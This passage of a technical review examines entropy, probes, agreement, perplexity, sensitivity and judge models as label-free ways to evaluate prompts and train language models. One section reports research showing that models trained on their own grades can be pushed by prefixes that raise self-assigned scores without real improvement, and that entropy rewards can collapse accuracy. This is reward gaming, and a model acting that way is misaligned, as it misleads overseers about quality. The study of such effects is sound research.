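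Models often answer even when they are allowed to decline. When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to their multiple-choice questions, the five open models chose it, on average, for 0.3% to 9.9% of the questions with false captions, and every model's average accuracy fell slightly. Rathnasuriya and Yang told code models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident. When asked to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, OpenCoder confidently wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang report the same pattern in the other models but give no counts.

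### Withholding answers, and what a correctness probe adds

A system can also use entropy to decide when to withhold an answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. The researchers chose a target error rate, used graded questions to find the uncertainty threshold that met it, and let the system answer new questions only when its uncertainty was below that threshold.

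Confident errors limit how safe a system can be when it uses entropy to decide which questions to decline. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based methods couldn't get the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. With Qwen3 4B on trivia, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of about zero, so no threshold could separate them.

The researchers then trained a correctness probe on graded answers and combined its prediction with the entropy. On average over the four models, this generally improved the detection of errors. The AUROCs for individual models on TriviaQA are more mixed:

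| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe helped most with Qwen, the model that gave so many wrong answers with almost no entropy. For Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy did better without the probe. Each model had only about 150 test questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

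Probes can detect errors that entropy misses because they don't depend on how the model divides its probability among answers. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, probes for 11 models had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA. But the researchers ran the probes on right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, and left answers written by the model to future work. The probes also didn't carry over well to other kinds of questions. A probe trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on another, which is near chance. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

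Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on confident errors about facts the model knew, and it did 1% to 5% better than existing methods on such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* adds a second model's internal computations to its probe, on the reasoning that different models often repeat different mistakes. This substantially improved the detection of repeated errors in three model families.

All these probes need graded answers for training, though perhaps not many. With 25 labelled examples, a simplified probe for GPT-2 reached 90% of the AUROC it had with the full data, although that was only 0.69. Researchers tested the probes to detect errors, not to choose between prompts. Since the single-dataset probes transferred poorly, anyone using one to compare prompts would need to check that it works equally well under each prompt.

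## What happens when prompts or models are optimised to lower entropy?

Optimising a little for low entropy often makes a model more accurate, but confidence tends to rise much more than accuracy, and further optimisation can undo the gain in accuracy. Researchers have seen this both when tuning prompts for image classifiers and when training language models to be more certain. This is probably because a model can become more confident in many ways, only some of which make it more accurate.

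### Searching is different from measuring

A search that generates candidates until one has low entropy also tends to find candidates that lower entropy without improving the answers. This is less of a risk when someone only measures entropy to compare three hand-written prompts.

Suppose the ordinary prompts for a task have accuracies spread evenly between 70% and 80%, and the model's confidence is always ten points above its accuracy. One prompt in a hundred is different. Perhaps because it contains a misleading hint, it makes the model 99% confident but only 65% accurate. A user draws prompts at random and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

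| Prompts searched | Chance of including a misleading one | Average confidence of the choice | Average accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 85% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 18% | 91% | 77% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% | 70% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% | 65% |

Accuracy rises at first because the search finds better ordinary prompts. It then falls because the search selects a misleading prompt whenever one is among the candidates. Confidence rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the drop in accuracy.

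This outcome depends on a few prompts having a far larger overconfidence gap (confidence minus accuracy) than the rest. If accuracy and the gap instead followed independent normal distributions, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, searching more prompts would keep improving accuracy. On average, the most confident of 100 prompts would be 4.5 points more accurate than a random one, and the most confident of 1,000 would be 5.8 points more accurate. But their confidence would be 12.5 and 16.2 points higher than a random prompt's, so the rise in confidence would still greatly overstate the gain in accuracy.

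### Tuning a prompt for a single image

The most direct test of lowering entropy through the prompt comes from image classification. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar those lists are. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and converting the similarities into probabilities.

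The prompt here is "a photo of a". CLIP represents each of its four tokens as a list of numbers, and a program can adjust these numbers directly, even if the result no longer corresponds to any words. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, and add the original.
2. Compute the class probabilities for all 64 under the starting prompt.
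3. Keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, since a crop may have cut out the object.
4. Average the probabilities of the remaining copies and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Adjust the prompt by one small step in the direction that lowers this entropy.
6. Classify the original image with the adjusted prompt.

The method uses no labels, and it starts again from "a photo of a" for the next image.

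The entropy in step 4 has the same two parts as uncertainty over paraphrases: the average entropy of the individual copies and the disagreement between them. The adjustment can therefore lower the entropy by making the copies agree or by making the model more confident about each copy. Only agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, because an answer that stays the same when the image is cropped probably depends on the object.

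Accuracy did improve, as these averages for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP show:

| | Starting prompt | 80 hand-written prompts combined | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and four variants | 59.1% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| Ten specialised datasets | 63.6% | 64.6% | 65.1% |

The largest gain, 6.9 points, was on a set of photographs that another model had misclassified. Accuracy on pet breeds fell by half a point. Combining 80 ordinary prompts, without using entropy, produced nearly two-thirds of the average gain.

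Some of the benefit also came from choosing copies (step 3) rather than tuning the prompt. On another version of CLIP, tuning without step 3 raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 45.9%, and adding step 3 raised it to 47.3%. Adjusting the prompt a second time added about 0.4 points, and further adjustments added nothing significant.

### What tuning does to calibration

*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2024) found that the same procedure made CLIP much more overconfident. On 11 datasets, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 to 0.116. On a set of textures, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.212.

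They also compared 80 fixed templates and found that some had similar accuracy but quite different ECEs, so hand-written prompts that are about equally accurate can differ in calibration. The better-calibrated templates, such as "this is a photo of", placed the texts for different classes further apart in CLIP's numerical space. Among templates within three points of the best accuracy, the correlation between this spread and ECE averaged −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

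Their repair, C-TPT, therefore rewards spread as well as low entropy. With t(i) for the numbers that represent class i's text, t̄ for their average over N classes, and a fixed weight λ, the program minimises:

entropy − λ × (1/N) Σ ‖t(i) − t̄‖

This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.051 and kept accuracy at 64.8%. The spread can be computed without labels, but it requires a separate text for each class, so it can't be applied directly to a chat model.

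Later work suggests that such repairs give up part of the gain. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, compared several on the same 11 datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 63.95% | 0.043 |
| Entropy tuning | 65.19% | 0.113 |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 0.052 |
| SoC, a 2026 method that also separates the class texts | 63.95% | 0.043 |
| Entropy tuning, with confidence rescaled afterwards | 65.19% | 0.043 |

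C-TPT kept half of the improvement in accuracy, and SoC kept none. The last row is Liang and colleagues' own method, which keeps the tuned prompt's answers but uses a temperature to bring its confidence back to roughly the starting prompt's level. This method works very well, which indicates that tuning mostly inflated confidence. If nearly all of the tuned prompt's calibration error is overconfidence, tuning raised average confidence by between 8 and 17 points and accuracy by 1.2 points.

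After the rescaling, a user also can't use confidence to choose between the prompts, because the model is about as confident with the tuned prompt as with the starting prompt, even though the tuned prompt gives more accurate answers.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, measured entropy before and after tuning. It fell almost as much when the prediction was wrong (0.44 nats on average) as when it was right (0.50 nats). They also found that for 20.9% of images, the averaged prediction across the copies favoured a different class from the prediction for the original image, so tuning sharpened a different answer from the one the user received.

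Their alternative moves the original image's prediction towards the average of the copies, and leaves it uncertain when the copies are uncertain or disagree. It minimises Σ q log(q/p), where q is that average and p is the prediction for the original, and which is zero when the two match. Entropy then fell by 0.25 nats on right predictions and rose by 0.14 on wrong ones. On ten datasets, its accuracy was 65.7% and its ECE was 0.037, compared with 64.6% and 0.117 for entropy tuning. This suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from using the altered copies, and doesn't require lowering entropy on every prediction.

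### Training a language model to be more certain

Researchers have also used entropy to change the model itself. Like using entropy to choose a prompt, this assumes that lowering entropy makes answers more accurate.

The most striking result is in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. A model wrote solutions to a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, and a program adjusted the model to lower the average token entropy of those solutions. Ten adjustments were enough to raise one model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming by 22 points. Other models gained much less or got worse:

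| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3 | 44.5 |

The last two models had already been post-trained, and SimpleRL-Zoo's post-training was reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The large gain at the top may be partly due to something specific to the Qwen-Math family. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen-Math models improved even when the rewards were random.

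The method also needs some labels. The training step uses no answer key, but choosing a problem that the model solved only some of the time required one. The table reports peak scores, and finding a peak also takes labels. After about ten steps, scores on mathematics began to decline even though entropy kept falling. Runs that differed only in their random seed could also differ in score by a factor of two.

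### Why the gains stop

Training on more problems doesn't prevent the decline. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding certainty as measured in three ways, including low average token entropy. The base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, and some ended up worse than before training. Qwen2.5-Math was again an exception and kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their lower initial entropy.

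Most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little. A model that learns to format its answers correctly can score higher without solving more problems. As training continued, the models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction. A model that stops revising its first approach will have lower entropy but correct fewer of its mistakes.

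In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own outputs, including agreement between repeated answers. Their mathematical analysis shows that such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. With enough sharpening, a model that gives an answer 60% of the time will always give it, right or wrong. As with choosing the lowest-entropy prompt for each question, this helps only if the model's usual answer is right.

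Sharpening alone would explain accuracy that rises and then levels off, or that declines steadily in a model that is usually wrong. A rise followed by a steep fall probably has another cause as well. Average token entropy depends on everything the model writes, so the model can also earn the reward by writing different text. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, training broke down and responses suddenly became much shorter.

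He et al. found that when collapse happens depends mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness, and much less on the details of training. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's preferred answers were all wrong at the start.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes an extreme case. The training reward was self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. In the reported runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero.

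Entropy can also collapse when training rewards only correct answers, which tends to make models overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that the models whose entropy fell the most in such training were the worst calibrated.

### Scoring answers with a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi propose replacing the model's own certainty with another model's opinion. One model writes a response, and a second model, the verifier, reads it and assigns a probability to each token. The score, which they call cross-model entropy, is the verifier's average surprise over the T tokens:

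−(1/T) Σ log v(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here v is the verifier's probability, and a lower score gives a higher reward. Despite its name, the score isn't the entropy of the first model's answers. The score doesn't change if the first model only becomes more confident in a response it would have written anyway.

They trained small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests, with a Gemma model as the verifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the responses from before and after training. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The model that was already instruction-tuned gained the least.

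In a further test on one small Qwen model, the choice of verifier mattered:

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| A model with random parameters | 55.8% |
| The same Qwen model | 63.0% |
| The best model from another family | 70.0% |

A random verifier contains no information about language, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier's judgement, though the rest seems to. Gorbett and Shirazi also report better results than with RENT, the method from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that rewards a model's own certainty. That comparison is hard to rely on, because they state in their limitations that they didn't run RENT directly.

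Using a second model stops the trained model from raising its reward just by agreeing with itself. But the score still measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct, so mistakes that both models share will get a high reward. In one of the paper's sample responses, the trained model answers "No" when asked whether the Facebook corporation changed its name, and then gives the new name.

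The reward can also still push entropy down. If the first model gives answers with probabilities p and the verifier gives them probabilities v, the average surprise over answers is:

−Σ p log v = H(p) + Σ p log(p/v)

The first term on the right is the first model's own entropy. Suppose the verifier gives Mercury 0.6 and Jupiter 0.4 as the planet with the shortest day. If a model copies these proportions, its answers have an average surprise of 0.67 nats under the verifier. If it always answers Mercury, the average is 0.51, so it gets a higher reward for always being wrong. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they didn't test long training runs or use the score to choose prompts.

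Outside evidence is another way to avoid relying on the model's agreement with itself. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train models that search for information. They note that a consistent bias or misleading search results can make a wrong answer the most common one. They group answers by meaning and give more weight to groups that the retrieved text supports. If 60% of the answers are wrong and 40% are right, but the right ones have enough support to multiply their weight by 1.65, the right answer moves slightly ahead. This helps more when the model is biased than when the retrieved text is misleading.

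### When a model grades its own answers

In self-rewarding optimisation, a model writes several answers, grades them, and trains on the resulting preferences. The reward is the model's explicit grade rather than entropy, but the method raises the same question of what happens when a model optimises a score it produces itself.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, found that placing a short text before a question could raise the grade a model gave its own answer without improving the rating from GPT-5, which served as an outside judge. When they trained models on questions with such prefixes, answer quality fell sharply. After three rounds of training on safety questions, GPT-5 approved 32.1% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers, down from 88.6%.

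To explain this, they define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's grades and the outside judge's on the model's current answers. They varied it by changing some of the grades. Llama-3.1-8B improved when agreement started at 84.8% or higher. At 80.6% it barely changed, and at 72.1% the share of approved answers fell by 13.3 points over three rounds. When agreement started at 17.0%, the share fell from 89.9% to 11.6%. The threshold differs between models and tasks, so 80% isn't a general rule. Measuring agreement also requires the outside judge that self-rewarding is meant to replace.

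Much of the damage occurred because the grader changed along with the model. Starting from 72.1% agreement, the share of approved answers fell by another 12.8 points after the first round when the model kept grading itself, but by only 0.1 points when an unchanged copy graded the answers. Searching only for a prompt avoids this feedback because it leaves the model unchanged.

Finding the prefixes is more like choosing a prompt, because Zhu and colleagues kept the model fixed. They deliberately looked for prefixes that raised the model's own grade and left the outside rating unchanged. Their success shows that a search can find such prefixes, but not how often a search for better prompts would pick one by accident.

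## How does entropy compare with other ways of evaluating prompts?

Checking answers against a key measures correctness directly, but telling two good prompts apart this way can take more than a thousand labelled questions. Entropy and its main alternatives need no labels. The alternatives are based on whether a prompt's answers agree with those from other prompts, how familiar the prompt's text is to the model, how much the answers change when the prompt is reworded, or which of two responses a judge model prefers. No label-free method reliably detects a mistake that every prompt leads to. Entropy has the further weakness that, among prompts that lead to the same mistake, it favours the one that makes the model most confident.

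| Method | What it observes | Cost per question | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers and the correct label | One answer per prompt, plus one label | Few, if the labels are right |
| Entropy and mutual information | Answer probabilities | One prediction per prompt | Confident errors |
| Agreement | The answers of all the prompts | One prediction per prompt | Errors that most prompts share |
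| Prompt perplexity | The text of the prompt and question | One reading per prompt, no answer | Any error in the answers |
| Sensitivity | Answers under many rewordings | About 30 answers per prompt | Errors that survive rewording |
| Judge model | Pairs of written responses | Two full responses and one judgement per comparison | Errors that the judge accepts |

### How many labelled questions it takes

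Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 70% and 75%, and the user tests each on its own random sample of n questions. The user wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With p and q for the two accuracies, the sample size for each prompt is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

which is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 questions per prompt and 2,500 labels in all. A gap of ten points, between 70% and 80%, would take only about 290 per prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar calculation for comparing models and suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions.

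Putting the same questions to both prompts is cheaper. It halves the number of labels immediately, because each label serves both prompts, and it usually reduces the noise as well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. If A and B are the two prompts' scores on a question, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both prompts tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. If the better prompt alone is right on 10% of the questions and the worse one alone on 5%, about 460 questions are enough. If the prompts disagree more often, with those shares at 20% and 15%, it takes about 1,090.

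Choosing a prompt also takes fewer labels than proving that it is better. In the 10% and 5% case, a user who picks the prompt with the higher score will pick the better one about 97% of the time with 200 questions and about 90% of the time with 100.

Repeating runs on the same questions does not replace testing more questions. In the politeness experiment, Meincke and colleagues ran each prompt 19,800 times, but on only 198 questions. When a question counts as correct if most of its 100 runs were right, the two wordings differ by 4 points on GPT-4o, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate this kind of uncertainty, with standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Its remedy for tests with several paraphrases of each question is to treat the question,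 not the paraphrase, as the unit of sampling.

Repeated runs show how much the result depends on the definition of "correct". Meincke and colleagues tested a prompt with and without an instruction specifying the format of the reply. When a question counted only if GPT-4o mini got it right in all 100 runs, the instruction raised the score by 12 points. When a majority of runs was enough, it made no significant difference. Someone who needs the right answer every time would therefore include the instruction, while someone who takes a vote over many runs has no clear reason to.

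### How often the best prompt changes

People often compare prompts on a few dozen or a few hundred questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how reliable these comparisons are. They used three small open models and two tasks, school mathematics problems and the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 20 prompts per task. They drew random samples of 50, 100 and 200 questions, five of each size. The models always picked their most probable token, so differences between runs came from which questions were in the sample.

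With 200 questions, the rankings from different samples had average correlations between 0.60 and 0.91, depending on the model and task. But the top prompt kept changing. In every combination of model and task, the five samples produced at least three different winners, and for Mistral on MMLU they produced five. (Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the more stable task, but in their own figures that is true only of Qwen.)

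This is roughly what we would expect from sampling error. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so prompts that are a point or two apart will often swap ranks. The swaps may not matter much, since Du and colleagues found that rankings were unstable mainly among prompts with similar average scores, while clearly bad prompts consistently ranked low.

They also tried subtracting a penalty from each prompt's average score if the score varied between samples. Compared with choosing by the average alone, this raised accuracy on a held-out sample in 6 of 18 settings, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 8. This is weak evidence for the penalty, and using a larger sample is more dependable.

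### Agreement with the other prompts

Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, use the prompts' own pooled answers as a makeshift answer key. The method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, add up the model's lead over all the questions, meaning the probability of its top answer minus that of the runner-up. Sort the prompts into two groups by this total and drop the less confident group.
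2. For each question, average the log-probability of every answer over the remaining prompts, and treat the highest as correct.
3. Choose the prompt that agrees with these answers most often.

The method's first step, a filter, is close to selecting for low entropy, so the method isn't entirely an alternative to entropy selection. But the filter adds little accuracy. On 11 datasets with T0, a model from 2021, the average candidate prompt had an accuracy of 60.7%. The chosen prompt reached 63.0% without the filter and 63.5% with it. Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from the filter, and they found agreement competitive mainly on tasks whose options are whole sentences.

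Choosing a prompt by agreement can work better than using a handful of labels. Liao and colleagues compared nine prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a small labelled set, five prompts tied for first place, but their accuracies on the test questions ranged from 73.3% to 86.3%. (The paper gives the size of the set as 16, although the percentages fit 33 questions.) Choosing by agreement selected the best of the nine, but that prompt answered only one more of the 277 test questions correctly than each of the next two.

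The makeshift key is only as good as the prompts behind it. Liao and colleagues replaced some of the candidates with deliberately bad ones:

| Share of bad prompts | Average candidate | Chosen by agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.95% | 62.20% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 58.45% | 62.07% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 54.90% | 58.98% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 50.93% | 51.45% | 0.5 |

The gain grows at first, because there are more bad prompts to avoid. It nearly disappears once most prompts in the pool are bad, because agreeing with the pool then often means repeating their errors.

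A stronger model can supply the reference answers instead. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K2P*, had a "teacher" model write prompts for two smaller models and chose among them by how often the smaller model's answers matched the teacher's. They show that the teacher's errors distort the comparison of two prompts only on questions where the prompts give different answers. If there are two possible answers and the teacher is wrong at random on a share e of the questions, a prompt with accuracy a has an expected agreement of

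e + (1 − 2e) × a

When e is 20%, accuracies of 70% and 75% become agreements of 62% and 65%. The more accurate prompt still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so detecting it takes roughly three times as many questions.

Small samples and repeated comparisons on the same questions can also distort the ranking, so the final choice uses 80 questions that weren't part of the search. In tests on four reasoning tasks with two small models, the models did better with the chosen prompts than without such instructions in seven of the eight settings. On average, the chosen prompts were 0.48 points less accurate than prompts from GEPA, a search method that used the correct answers. These results reflect the whole method, including how the teacher writes the prompts, so they don't show how well agreement alone picks the best candidate.

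### The perplexity of the prompt

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) judge prompts by their perplexity, without looking at the model's answers. They suggest that a model performs better when a prompt resembles text it saw often in training, and they use low perplexity as a sign of this. They start with a few hand-written prompts and expand them to about 100 by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. They then insert 1,000 inputs into each prompt, average the perplexity of the resulting texts, and keep the three prompts with the lowest average.

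The relation between perplexity and accuracy varied by task. With OPT 175B, the rank correlation was −0.81 on classifying news topics, so prompts with lower perplexity strongly tended to be more accurate, but it was +0.23 on detecting offensive tweets. Over seven classification tasks, the three chosen prompts were on average 1.8 points more accurate than the hand-written ones with OPT, and 2.3 points more accurate with Bloom, another large model from 2022.

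The averages include a large failure on news topics, where Bloom's accuracy was 51.0% with the prompts chosen by perplexity and 63.5% with the hand-written ones. The average over all 108 candidates was 50.3%, so most of the loss came from paraphrases that were worse than the originals, and selecting by perplexity did not screen them out.

Perplexity also seems to miss much of what makes a prompt suit a particular model. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. A fluent prompt can still contain a false hint, and perplexity doesn't measure how that hint affects the answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, choosing prompts by perplexity did worse than choosing them at random.

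### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure how much a model's answers change when a prompt is reworded. A language model writes 29 rewordings of a task description, which together with the original makes 30 versions. With p̄(y) for the average probability of answer y over these versions and C for the number of permitted answers, the sensitivity on one question is

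S = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y) / log C

If the model answers Jupiter for 27 versions of the prompt and Saturn for 3 on the four-option planet question, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the sensitivity is 0.33/1.39 = 0.23. Sensitivity is the entropy over paraphrases from the discussion of calibration, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each version gets practically the same answer every time, and nearly all of the entropy comes from differences in wording.

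Consistency compares two questions that have the same correct label. It is 1 minus the total variation distance between their average answer distributions. If the model labels one positive review positive under 90% of the versions and another under 60%, the distance is 0.30 and the consistency is 0.70. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires labels, because the user has to know which questions have the same correct answer.

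Errica and colleagues caution that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean good performance. They compared three prompting strategies: a plain task description, one with class definitions added, and one with an example of each class added. For Llama 3 70B and Mixtral on five datasets, the least sensitive strategy also had the highest F1 in 7 of 10 cases, when chance would give about three. The two may therefore be related, but there are clear exceptions. When Llama 3 sorted scientific abstracts, the least sensitive strategy had the lowest F1 (0.580, compared with 0.627 for the plain description).

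Sensitivity is also measured across a group of rewordings, so it can help to choose between strategies but not between two wordings within the same group. And a model can score well for the wrong reason. In the first version of their paper, Errica and colleagues note that a model that always predicts the same class has a sensitivity near 0 and a consistency near 1, which are the ideal values. They also suggest using sensitivity to find the individual questions that most need a human label.

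### Asking a judge model

A judge model can evaluate written responses, including open-ended ones with no list of options. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees two prompts' responses to the same question and picks the better one. On multiple-choice tasks, it picks the response whose answer it considers correct, or the one with better reasoning if both give the same answer.

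Comparing every pair among 20 prompts on 100 questions would take 19,000 judgements. The program uses only 750 by concentrating on informative pairs. It continually updates its estimate of how likely each prompt is to beat each of the others, and matches a likely overall winner with an opponent that might still beat it. Twice during the search, it replaces the ten weakest prompts with new variants of the strongest. It finally chooses the prompt that beats the most other prompts more than half the time.

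This method gave the best result of the label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B as both the judge and the model answering the questions. On a task about who is lying, accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 76.6% without any instruction. But on two tasks, the chosen prompt did slightly worse than no instruction.

The quality of the judge explains much of the variation. On questions where two prompts gave different answers, it picked the right one this often:

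| Judge | Naming shapes from drawing commands | Tracking seven objects | Who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

If a judge is right with probability r and errs equally in both directions, a prompt's measured advantage is its true advantage multiplied by 2r − 1. With a judge that is right 59% of the time, a five-point lead in accuracy looks like 0.9 points, and detecting it takes about 30 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge would need. With a judge that is right 87% of the time, it takes fewer than twice as many. This fits the results on the shapes task, where the Llama judge chose a prompt with 59.8% accuracy, while using labels to select from the same candidates gave 71.2%.

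Wu, Verma and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to pay for a stronger judge during the search and then use the resulting prompt with a cheaper model. The other is to give less weight to verdicts based only on reasoning, so that the winner gets, for example, 0.7 of a point and the loser 0.3. They also tested whether their prompts scored well only because they matched the judge's own preferences. On one set of open-ended questions, four judges from other model families still scored their prompts higher than those of a rival method, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But they acknowledge that the search may reward a particular style, since it optimises for the judge's preferences rather than the true measure.

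### A mistake that every prompt makes

The methods differ most clearly on a question that every prompt gets wrong. Suppose all 20 prompts lead the model to say that Mercury has the shortest day. Labelled accuracy gives each prompt zero for the question. Agreement gives each prompt a full point, and sensitivity is zero, its ideal value. These two methods score the wrong answer as favourably as a correct one, but every prompt gets the same score, so the question doesn't affect which prompt is chosen. Perplexity is unaffected because it ignores the answers.

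Entropy and the judge do distinguish between the prompts, but for bad reasons. The entropy score is best for the prompt that makes the model most confident in Mercury, which is the wrong answer. The judge sees two identical answers, so it compares the reasoning and prefers the more convincing argument for Mercury.

If 15 prompts instead lead to Mercury and 5 to Jupiter, scoring by agreement penalises the five prompts that are right. The judge may do better here than any other label-free method, because the answers differ and it can pick Jupiter if it has learned the correct answer. If it has learned the same misconception, it will pick Mercury.

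### A procedure that combines the methods

Since the methods miss different errors, a user can start with the ones that don't need labels and save the labels for the final choice. Some evidence supports each of the steps below, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Run about 20 varied prompts on several hundred unlabelled questions, and discard any that give nearly the same answer to everything. Experiments partly support this step, since Lu and colleagues found that most failing prompts overused one label and that selecting for varied answers helped. The use of a fixed cut-off is inference, and it would be wrong for a task where one answer really is that common.
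2. Rank the rest by mutual information and keep the top four or five. Experiments support this for classification with base models released up to 2022. Its use with current post-trained models is inference.
3. Label about 200 questions, drawn at random, and test every shortlisted prompt on the same ones. The advantage of pairing follows from statistics, and Sorensen and colleagues found that labels often beat mutual information once there were more than a few.
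4. Compare the prompts' accuracy, and compute each one's overconfidence gap. Accuracy decides the choice. The gap follows from its definition, but using it to decide how far to trust the prompt's confidence later is inference.
5. Read the wrong answers that have low entropy. This is inference too, though experiments on misleading contexts and popular misconceptions show that such errors are common enough to look for.

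Here is an invented example in which a company sorts customer emails into four categories. Three of the 20 prompts put more than 95% of the emails in one category, so the user drops them. The four with the highest mutual information give these results on 200 labelled emails:

| Prompt | Mutual information (nats) | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 97% | 74% | 23 points |
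| B | 1.00 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| C | 0.95 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| D | 0.90 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |

Mutual information alone would have selected prompt A, which is seven points less accurate than B. Suppose B is right and A is wrong on 22 emails, and the reverse is true on 8. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the user can reject A with some confidence. B and C differ by two emails, which is no evidence that either is better, and the user might reasonably choose the shorter one.

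The shortlist reduces the risk of choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 76% on 200 questions, while the best of four would score about 73%. For a task like this one, the shortlist doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because one label per email is enough to score all 20 prompts. On open-ended tasks, though, a person has to grade every response, so the shortlist also cuts the grading from 4,000 responses to 800.

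Prompt B still gets 38 emails wrong. Suppose 12 of those errors have an entropy below 0.2 nats, and 9 of the 12 are refund requests that the model filed under "billing". The prompt probably lacks an instruction for refunds, and adding one sentence might fix it. If all four prompts produce the same low-entropy error, the user should first check whether the label is wrong, and then consider whether the model may have learned something false that no rewording will correct. The user needs to test any change to the prompt on freshly labelled emails, because the change was based on the old ones.
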